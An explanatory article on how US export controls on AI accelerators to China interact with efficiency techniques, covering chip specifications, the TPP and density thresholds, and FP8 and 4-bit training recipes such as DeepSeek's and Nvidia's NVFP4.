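# Efficiency techniques that depend on particular AI chips, and export controls

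## AI chips and the export rules that divide them

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful accelerators to China, and it has changed which chips count as "most powerful" several times. Over the same years engineers have made models much cheaper to train and run, partly by reducing the amount of arithmetic and partly by doing it faster.

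Some of those savings work on any accelerator once someone has written the software. Others need a feature that only certain chips have, such as circuits for 4-bit numbers or very fast links among dozens of chips. The export rules limit how many fast chips a Chinese developer can buy, and they may also prevent it from using techniques that its competitors use to get more from each chip. The size of that second loss depends on what the chips contain and exactly what the rules measure.

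### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add numbers in parallel. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips beside these units, holds the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate results. Ports connect the accelerator to other accelerators. Nvidia's fastest links, called NVLink, connect accelerators within a server or rack, and a slower network such as InfiniBand connects the servers.

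Training depends on a chip's arithmetic speed, its memory and its links to other chips. At each step, the chip reads each layer's parameters from memory, multiplies them with the data and writes the results back. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. Each chip handles only a share of the data or of the model, so the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin. Often the model is too large to fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

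Slow memory or slow links leave the arithmetic units idle. The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its memory delivers only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the chip must perform about 295 operations per byte fetched to stay busy. Training can reach that ratio because thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) pass through the same parameters together. When a model answers a user, it writes one token at a time and reuses each parameter much less, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. A chip can therefore be poor at training but good at serving users.

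### Training time as a formula

A single identity ties these quantities together:

training time = 6 × active parameters × tokens / (chips × peak speed × MFU)

The numerator is the arithmetic the model needs. For each token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass and about twice that in the backward pass, for a total of six operations. Only active parameters count, because in a mixture of experts (MoE) model each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The denominator is the arithmetic the hardware delivers. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic the model needs divided by what the chips could have done at their peak in the same time. Waiting for memory, links and other chips lowers MFU, as do smaller overheads that the factor of six leaves out.

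DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the identity. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU* reports that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip therefore averaged about 327 trillion operations per second, against a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, so MFU was about 33%. However, MFU depends on which peak is used. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and against that peak the same run's MFU was about 17%.

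Each kind of efficiency technique changes a different term. A mixture of experts lowers the number of active parameters. Better training data can lower the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given ability. Number formats with fewer bits raise peak speed if the chip has circuits for them. Careful programming raises MFU by keeping the arithmetic units supplied with data and overlapping communication with computation. Faster links also raise MFU. Programming cannot raise peak speed, because the chip's circuits determine it.

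A hardware-dependent gain appears in full only on chips with a certain feature. The speedup from 4-bit arithmetic is one example. Nvidia's B200, of the Blackwell generation, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The H100, from the preceding Hopper generation, has no 4-bit floating-point units. A programmer can save memory by storing 4-bit numbers on it, but the chip has to convert them to a wider format before multiplying, so the multiplication runs no faster.

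A portable efficiency gain is available on any accelerator once the software exists. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic in this way. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it would use the same share on a Huawei chip. This 18-fold difference overstates the gain, since a model that used all 671 billion each time would probably be more capable. In practice, portable and chip-dependent gains overlap. When the experts sit on different chips, tokens must travel between them, so a design that saves arithmetic on any chip also puts a load on links that only some chips have.

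### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, wrote its first rule on AI chips in October 2022. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), controlled a chip only if it met two conditions. Its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total, counting both directions across all ports. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most applications to sell such chips to China, meaning it expected to refuse them.

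Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, met both conditions. Its 312 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 16 bits, give 4,992, and its NVLink ports carry 600 GB/s. The H100 far exceeded both thresholds. The rule did not cover chips that missed either condition, so Nvidia only had to reduce one of the two, and it chose link speed. The A800 is an A100 with NVLink at 400 GB/s, and the H800 is an H100 with NVLink at 400 GB/s instead of 900. The rule's wording left little room for a smaller reduction. BIS included chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, which ruled out a software limit that a buyer could undo. It also counted every port, so the H800's connection to its host processor adds 128 GB/s, for a total of 528.

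The H800 has the same memory bandwidth as the H100, though many articles blame its shortcomings on memory. Nvidia's specifications give both chips 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) as modules for eight-chip NVLink servers, the kind DeepSeek used, and 2 TB/s as plug-in cards. TechRadar, for one, lists the H800 at 2 TB/s and compares it with the later H200 at 4.8 TB/s. Nvidia had no legal reason to slow the memory, because the 2022 threshold expressly excluded traffic between a chip and its working memory. The H800 also matches the H100 in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Besides the links between chips, Nvidia cut only 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for neural networks.

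The 2022 rule could lower MFU, the only hardware term in the identity that programmers can improve, but it left peak speed unchanged.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped link bandwidth as a criterion and kept the measure of computing power, renaming it total processing performance (TPP). TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so TPP equals the data-sheet speed times the bit length. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts. BIS uses the speeds for dense matrices. Nvidia's headline figures are often twice as high because they assume "sparse"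 matrices, in which the chip can skip half the entries.

Halving the bits while doubling the speed leaves TPP where it was. BIS itself gives the example of 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which come to 4,800. The same holds for real chips:

- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, then 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and 9,000 × 4 = 36,000

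TPP therefore treats number formats equally. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 could perform 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 592 trillion at 4 bits if its designer included the circuits, and the rule would treat it the same way. The B200 needs a licence because its TPP is far over the limit in every format, and no clause in the rule singles out 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia sold a chip with 4-bit units in China in 2025, in the GeForce RTX 5090 D, a Blackwell graphics card for gamers that lacks NVLink and high-bandwidth memory. The choice of format affects TPP only when a designer favours one format over others. Nvidia's GB300 runs 4-bit numbers three times as fast as 8-bit ones, which raises its TPP from 40,000 to 60,000.

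If the rule set a threshold on TPP alone, a manufacturer could avoid it by selling one large chip as several small ones. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. Cutting a chip into quarters divides its TPP by four but leaves its density unchanged. The strictest category covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

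The A800 and H800 now needed licences because Nvidia had left their arithmetic performance unchanged. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link bandwidth, the criterion BIS removed. Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the new threshold of 2,400. Its Hopper die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. Since link bandwidth was no longer restricted, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. It also gave the chip 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has.

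The H20 needs only 37 operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, which suits it to serving users. In training, software cannot make up for the loss of 85% of the H100's arithmetic throughput. Even if every 8-bit unit in 2,048 H20s ran without pause, which never happens, DeepSeek-V3 would have taken 63 days to train. The H800s took 57 days while running at a sixth of their 8-bit peak.

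### Licences, halts and rented chips, 2025–2026

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence too. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant these licences. After a summit with President Xi in October, President Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell. He made a larger concession in December. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with faster and larger memory, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.

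On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, so it is below both limits. The B200 exceeds both, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

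The conditions require an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China and several other countries. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Taken literally, this last condition would allow almost no exports of a chip like the H20, which Nvidia made for China and did not market in the United States, even though the H20 is weaker than the H200 by every measure the ceilings use.

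All these rules governed where chips went, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in another country. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule to address that gap, and it took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sites networked to work as one data centre count as one.

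That limit equals about 758 H100s, 333 B200s or 200 GB300 chips, so a Chinese company can still rent a fair-sized cluster for experiments or for serving users without triggering the rule. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to 32 million, so a training run like DeepSeek-V3's would need a licence or much more time.

Data centres that already provide such a service have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying customers headquartered in the US. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor had declined to enforce since that May. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier overseas deployments contestable.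 Public comments are open until 19 January 2027. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that China's commerce ministry objected within a day of the filing.

In the same week, on 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). So at the start of December 2026, the US government might license the H200 for sale to China, but Nvidia was not delivering it. The rules may well become stricter next. Tao cites the White House adviser Kevin Hassett, who said on 29 November that Washington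 would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

The table compares these chips with each other and with two of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the main domestic alternative. Speeds are peak rates for dense computation, in trillions of operations per second, from the manufacturers' published specifications. Link figures for the Nvidia chips and the Ascend 910C are totals for both directions. Those for the 950DT are from Huawei's September 2025 announcement, when it planned to release the chip at the end of 2026.

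| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit floating point | Memory, TB/s | Links, GB/s | TPP | Position on sale to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 624 (integer only) | none | 2.0 | 400 | 4,992 | Licence needed since November 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 3.35 | 900 | 15,832 | Licence needed since 2022; case by case since January 2026 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 3.35 | 400 | 15,832 | Licence needed since November 2023 |
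| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 4.0 | 900 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025; no shipments |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 4.8 | 900 | 15,832 | Case by case since January 2026; no shipments |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |
| GB300 (per GPU) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 60,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 (integer only) | none | 3.2 | 784 | 12,032 | Chinese product |
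| Ascend 950DT | not announced | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 8,000 | Chinese product |

Chinese companies may keep using the A800s, H800s and H20s they bought while sales were legal, so the table's older rows still describe working data centres. None of the Nvidia chips in the table that they could lawfully import supports 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. The Ascend 950DT supports it at somewhat less than a quarter of the B200's speed, and its links are slightly faster than the B200's.

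## Low-precision number formats and the chips that run them

Chips have a higher peak speed with short number formats, but a developer can use that speed only if a model still learns with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Training with them requires extra rounding and rescaling, and newer chips do more of this work in hardware.

### Sign, exponent and fraction

A floating-point number has one sign bit, some exponent bits that set its size to within a factor of two, and some fraction bits that place it between one power of two and the next. Its value is

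(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction)

where the bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. FP8 has two versions. E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, reaches 448, and E5M2 gives up one fraction bit to reach 57,344. FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, which leaves eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To get 6, set both exponent bits and the fraction bit. The exponent is then 3, minus a bias of 1, and the fraction is one half, so the value is 4 × 1.5. (An exponent field of zero follows a special rule, which yields 0 and 0.5.)

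A number format's exponent bits determine its range, and its fraction bits determine its precision. BF16 can represent 128 values that are at least 2 and less than 4, while E4M3 can represent 8 and FP4 only two (2 and 3).

Shorter numbers save memory on any chip. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take 1,342 gigabytes in BF16, 671 in FP8 and about 336 in FP4. Shorter numbers also cut memory traffic in the same proportion, so they can speed up text generation even if the arithmetic runs no faster. Faster arithmetic requires circuits built for the shorter format. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of binary digits it multiplies (the fraction plus an implied leading 1). That number is eight in BF16, four in FP8's E4M3 format and two in FP4, so a designer can fit many more low-precision multipliers in the same area.

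### A shared scale for each block

Most of a model's parameters are far smaller than 0.5, so rounding them directly to FP4 would turn them into zeros. Software divides them by a scale factor that brings the largest one close to FP4's maximum of 6, then rounds them and stores the scale factor so that the chip can multiply by it later. A single scale factor for a whole matrix works badly, because one outlier (a value much larger than the rest) pushes everything else towards zero. Block scaling gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group.

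The Open Compute Project, an industry group, standardised the "microscaling" formats MXFP8 and MXFP4. Both group numbers into blocks of 32 that share one scale, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale as an E4M3 number, which can fall between powers of two. Since E4M3 has a limited range, NVFP4 adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

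If the largest value in a block is 3.4, the ideal scale is 3.4 / 6, or about 0.567. MXFP4 rounds this up to the next power of two, which is 1. NVFP4 rounds it to the nearest E4M3 number, 0.5625, if we ignore the matrix-wide scale.

| Original | MXFP4: divided by 1 | Rounded | Restored | NVFP4: divided by 0.5625 | Rounded | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.04 | 6 | 3.375 |
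| −2.2 | −2.2 | −2 | −2 | −3.91 | −4 | −2.25 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.13 | 2 | 1.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.281 |

MXFP4 leaves the magnitudes 4 and 6 unused here and rounds the smallest number to zero. This block is close to the format's worst case, which occurs when the largest value is just above 3, according to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). If the largest value were 6, both formats would use a scale of 1 and give the same result. Rounding the MXFP4 scale down to 0.5 would make the grid finer but clip everything above 3. In screening runs for *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) found that rounding up works better for gradients and activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers).

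### Native support, storage and emulation

A chip supports a format natively if its arithmetic units accept numbers in that format and multiply them at the corresponding speed. Blackwell natively supports MXFP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Hopper natively supports plain FP8, but not FP4 or block scales.

A chip without native support for a low-precision format can still store numbers in that format and widen them before multiplying, as Hopper can with FP4. With FP4 storage, the chip reads about half as many bytes as with FP8. This can speed up text generation but does little for training, and the conversion takes time.

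In full emulation, software rounds each number to the value it would have in FP4, but stores and multiplies it in a wider format. Researchers can then see how well a model would learn in FP4, but they save no memory or arithmetic. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Full-Stack FP4* on Nvidia A800s, which have neither FP8 nor FP4 units. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 64 billion tokens, once in BF16 and once in emulated NVFP4. The BF16 run used two eight-GPU servers, and the emulated run used four to make up for the slow simulation. The emulated run's final loss (the error in predicting the next token) was 2.286, which was 0.838% higher than the BF16 run's 2.267. To measure real speed, the team had to use a Blackwell gaming card, the RTX 5090, and they tested only four layers of a model.

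A laboratory without data-centre Blackwell chips can still develop a 4-bit training recipe. This takes more computation than ordinary training, and the recipe saves no computation until the laboratory gets chips with FP4 units.

### DeepSeek-V3's FP8 recipe on Hopper

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, reports that no open large model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3. The difficulty was maintaining accuracy, and DeepSeek solved it in software.

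Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications, which compute the layer's output, the gradient of its input and the gradient of its weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes running all three in FP8, using E4M3 throughout. The embeddings, the output layer, the router that chooses experts, the normalisation layers and attention are more sensitive to low precision, so DeepSeek kept them in BF16 or FP32, the 32-bit format. It also kept a master copy of the weights in FP32, because a single training step changes most weights by less than the gap between adjacent FP8 values.

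DeepSeek used a separate scale for each 1 × 128 tile of activations (128 consecutive channels of one token) and each 128 × 128 block of weights. It computed each scale from the largest value currently in the tile or block.

A second problem was that Hopper's Tensor Cores, Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units, add FP8 products imprecisely. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the unit takes 32 products, shifts them to match the largest exponent, keeps 13 fraction bits and cuts off the rest. The technical report gives the precision as about 14 bits, which matches if that figure includes the leading 1. FP32 has 23 fraction bits. With only 13, a running total of 5,000 can change only in steps of 0.5, so adding 0.4 leaves it unchanged. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly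 2%.

DeepSeek's remedy was to interrupt the sum. After every 128 products, its program moves the partial sum out of the Tensor Core to the GPU's ordinary cores, which add it to a running total in FP32. As Colfax Research describes it, this happens after each run of four consecutive matrix instructions. Because 128 is also the width of a tile, the ordinary cores can apply the scales at the same moment:

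output = sum over groups of 128 of [activation scale × weight scale × (sum of the 128 products)]

The Tensor Cores compute the inner sum and the ordinary cores do the rest. To keep the Tensor Cores from idling, DeepSeek ran two groups of threads at once, so one could multiply while the other moved its results. Zhao and colleagues still list the constant data movement as a significant inefficiency.

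In trial runs on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the recipe's loss in accuracy relative to BF16 stayed below 0.25%. DeepSeek later published the matrix-multiplication programs as a library, DeepGEMM. The speed-up depends on Hopper's FP8 units, so the programs would bring no such gain on an A800.

### What Blackwell does in hardware

Zhao and colleagues asked chip designers to build Tensor Cores that accept the scale factors and complete the whole sum internally. They named Blackwell as an example. The table compares the steps.

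| Step | Hopper, with DeepSeek's recipe | Blackwell, with MXFP8 or NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest value in each block and choose a scale | Software | Software |
| Multiply | Tensor Cores, 8-bit | Tensor Cores, 8-bit or 4-bit |
| Apply the scales | Ordinary cores, every 128 products | Tensor Cores, every 32 or 16 products |
| Add up the partial sums | Tensor Cores at about 14 bits, then ordinary cores in FP32 | Tensor Cores, with an FP32 result |
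| Round randomly to FP4 (explained below) | Software | A single conversion instruction |

Blackwell's peak speed for MXFP8 is twice its BF16 peak, but a training run gains much less. The cloud company Nebius and the team behind PyTorch, a machine-learning library, measured this by training the DeepSeek-V3 architecture at its full 671 billion parameters on 256 B200s. In BF16 with standard communication software, the run processed 651 tokens per second. DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for moving tokens between experts on different chips, raised that to 859, or 32% more. Adding MXFP8 raised it to 918, about 7% more than with DeepEP alone and 41% above the baseline.

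MXFP8 therefore raised throughput by about 7%, from 859 to 918 tokens per second. That is 59 of the 267 tokens per second gained, and communication accounts for the rest. A 7% gain would be expected if about 13% of the work had run twice as fast. PyTorch could apply MXFP8 only to the experts' matrix multiplications, because its compiler did not yet support the format for the other linear layers in this set-up. No run used MXFP8 alone, but its gain would probably have been even smaller, since the chips would have spent more of their time waiting for tokens.

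The format can probably do better than this test showed, because the software was far from well tuned. PyTorch does not specify whether its figures are per GPU, but TorchTitan, the training program it used, normally reports them that way. If they are per GPU, each B200 processed fewer tokens per second than DeepSeek's H800s, which averaged about 1,470 each on the same architecture. On a smaller 16-billion-parameter model, MXFP8 and BF16 gave indistinguishable loss curves over 1,500 steps, which is a short run for pretraining.

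### Pretraining in 4 bits

Nvidia's NVFP4 paper was the first public demonstration that a model with billions of parameters could be trained on trillions of tokens in 4-bit precision. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with a copy trained in FP8 using block scales like DeepSeek's. The model combines Transformer layers with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention that takes less compute. The 4-bit training required four measures besides the format.

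- **Some layers stayed in BF16.** Training diverged when Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4. The final layers were the most sensitive, so it kept the last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, along with the first two. That came to 16% of the linear layers.
- **A Hadamard transform spread out the outliers.** This multiplies each group of 16 values by a fixed matrix of positive and negative ones, suitably scaled. In a group of four, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4), which is much easier to represent with one shared scale. Applying the transform to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the exact result unchanged. Nvidia also flipped signs at random, to catch outliers that happen to line up with the matrix, and used the transform only for the gradients of the weights.
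- **Weights shared scales over squares of 16 × 16.** The backward pass uses each weight matrix turned on its side. With scales along rows only, the same weight would round to one value going forward and another going back, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different function from the one the model computed. Square blocks round the same way in both directions.
- **Gradients used stochastic rounding.** Rounding to the nearest value always turns 2.2 into 2, and such errors can add up. Stochastic rounding turns 2.2 into 3 one time in five and into 2 otherwise, so the average is right.

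Attention, embeddings and normalisation also stayed at higher precision.

For most of training, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% above the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate fell. Benchmark scores were close. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did better on grade-school mathematics (92.27% against 89.08%) and worse on the average of two coding tests (56.67% against 59.52%). Nvidia suspects the coding difference is noise. Switching the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training cut the loss gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of all the computation at higher precision.

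The paper focused on accuracy and did not report how much faster the 4-bit run was. It compared the two 4-bit formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss.

#### What the 2026 studies changed

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested which of these measures are necessary. They trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, each on up to 1 trillion tokens. They found that the square weight blocks were unnecessary. Finer scales along one dimension worked better, as long as the backward pass started from the already rounded weights. They also replaced stochastic rounding of gradients with a method called MS-EDEN, which rotates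 the numbers randomly and then corrects the scale, so that the average stays right but individual errors are smaller. For the other numbers, they chose between two scales for each block.

The BF16 layers, however, were necessary. With every layer in NVFP4, even the improved recipe diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

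That is a reason for caution about shorter studies. Ding and colleagues trained every block of their model in emulated FP4 without trouble, keeping only a small component of each matrix in BF16, but they stopped at 64 billion tokens. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 60 billion in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*. They tracked where outliers come from and found that they move between channels early in training, then settle in a few fixed ones. Because those channels stay fixed, software can identify them periodically and add back what rounding removed. With this correction and higher precision for the most sensitive operations, the gap to BF16 fell from 0.94% to 0.58%. It is unknown whether that holds over trillions of tokens.

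| Study | Model | Tokens | Compared with | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion, hybrid | 10 trillion | FP8 | Just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion, hybrid | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| Dong and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.58% |
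| Ding and colleagues (emulated) | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.838% |
| Hu | 8 billion | Up to 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 2.11% |

Hu's study also measured training speed for Llama 3 models on chips with FP4 units. In BF16, each GPU processed 18,800 tokens per second. With Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software, it processed 27,600, or 47% more, and with Hu's fastest custom programs it processed 37,900, about twice as many as in BF16. Both gains are well below the fourfold difference in peak speed between FP4 and BF16 on a GB200. Finding scales, packing numbers and arranging them in memory take up much of the time, and Hu's programs combine these tasks into fewer steps.

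The faster versions also ended with higher loss. The standard NVFP4 run finished 1.34% above BF16, and an MXFP4 version that processed 37,200 tokens per second finished 2.11% above. Even small gaps matter because loss falls slowly with more data. In Nvidia's comparison of formats, making up about one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, the extra tokens would cancel most or all of the speed-up in Hu's runs. This probably overstates the extra data needed, because Hu's models saw far fewer tokens, and at that stage additional data still lowers loss quickly. Finishing in BF16 would also recover part of the gap. But the net saving from 4-bit pretraining is clearly much smaller than the peak speeds suggest, and no public study has yet measured both speed and accuracy on a frontier-sized model.

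### FP4 weights in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek used FP4 more cautiously in the two V4 models it released in 2026, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and V4-Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company introduced FP4 only after pretraining, through quantization-aware training, in which the model is trained with rounded weights so that it can adapt to the rounding before release. Consistent with this, the documentation for the serving software vLLM lists the experts as FP8 in the pretrained V4-Flash-Base and FP4 in the finished V4-Flash.

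Each training step begins with the FP32 master copy of an expert's weights. The software rounds these to MXFP4, converts the result to FP8 and does all the multiplications in FP8. It then applies the gradient directly to the FP32 copy, as if the rounding had not happened. Without this shortcut the weights would not train, because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient there is zero.

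The conversion from FP4 to FP8 loses no information. Each 128 × 128 block of FP8 weights has one scale but covers 512 MXFP4 blocks, each with its own scale. FP8's two extra exponent bits can represent the differences among those scales as long as the largest is no more than 16,384 times the smallest, a ratio set by the limits of the two formats. DeepSeek checked that its weights met this condition and could then reuse its FP8 training software unchanged. In reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and learns from their scores, DeepSeek generated the answers with the real FP4 weights so that the model behaved as it would for users.

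DeepSeek also used FP4 in part of the indexer, the component that selects which earlier tokens the model should attend to. In that part, the chip multiplies FP4 by FP4. For the experts, it multiplies FP4 weights by FP8 activations, which on existing hardware has the same peak speed as multiplying FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could make this mixed operation a third more efficient. For now, the experts' FP4 weights mainly reduce memory use and data traffic, including on chips with no FP4 units.

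#### Serving V4 on Hopper

V4-Pro would take about 1,600 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. It would take about 850 gigabytes if all its weights were in MXFP4, which is a close estimate because the experts make up nearly all of the model. Eight H200s have a total of 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the MXFP4 version but not the one-byte version.

A Hopper chip needs extra software to benefit from FP4 weights. The research firm SemiAnalysis recorded the configurations available on V4's release day. Most used DeepSeek's mixed FP4 and FP8 weights as published, but those for the H200 and AMD's MI355X did not. By August, LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, had a solution for the H20, described in *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). It keeps the experts in MXFP4 and combines them with FP8 activations, which reduces memory traffic and the memory the weights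 occupy. The freed space can hold the stored context of more users.

Blackwell chips can also run V4 with 4-bit activations. In a post on serving V4 with GB300 chips, PyTorch describes a version of the expert program that rounds activations to FP4 so that the chip can multiply at its full 4-bit speed. PyTorch reports a negligible loss of accuracy. Nvidia (2026) released a version of V4-Flash in NVFP4, also with 4-bit activations, and lists only Blackwell as compatible hardware. Because MXFP4 and NVFP4 use the same eight magnitudes, Nvidia could copy the weights bit for bit and rewrite only the scales. Scores barely changed, at 91.5% in both formats on a test of graduate-level science and 73.7% against 74.7% on a test of work at a computer terminal.

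The generations also differ in memory capacity. Nvidia's deployment guide *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* allows the full context of one million tokens on B200s but only 86,016 tokens on H200s, because the H200s run out of memory.

### Formats on Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C has units for 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer (INT8) arithmetic, but none for FP8 or FP4. To run a model published in FP8, engineers can convert the weights to BF16, which doubles their size, or to INT8, which keeps the size and runs at twice the 16-bit speed. INT8 values are evenly spaced, whereas FP8 values lie closer together near zero, so INT8 loses more detail in the small numbers of a block that contains an outlier. That loss is often acceptable for serving a finished model. DeepSeek's FP8 training recipe has no direct equivalent on the 910C, so BF16 is the safe choice for training.

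The Ascend 950 generation closes much of this gap. Huawei announced in September 2025 that these chips would support FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4. In August 2025, DeepSeek trained its V3.1 model with power-of-two scales, like those of MXFP8, and said it had designed the format for the coming generation of Chinese accelerators.

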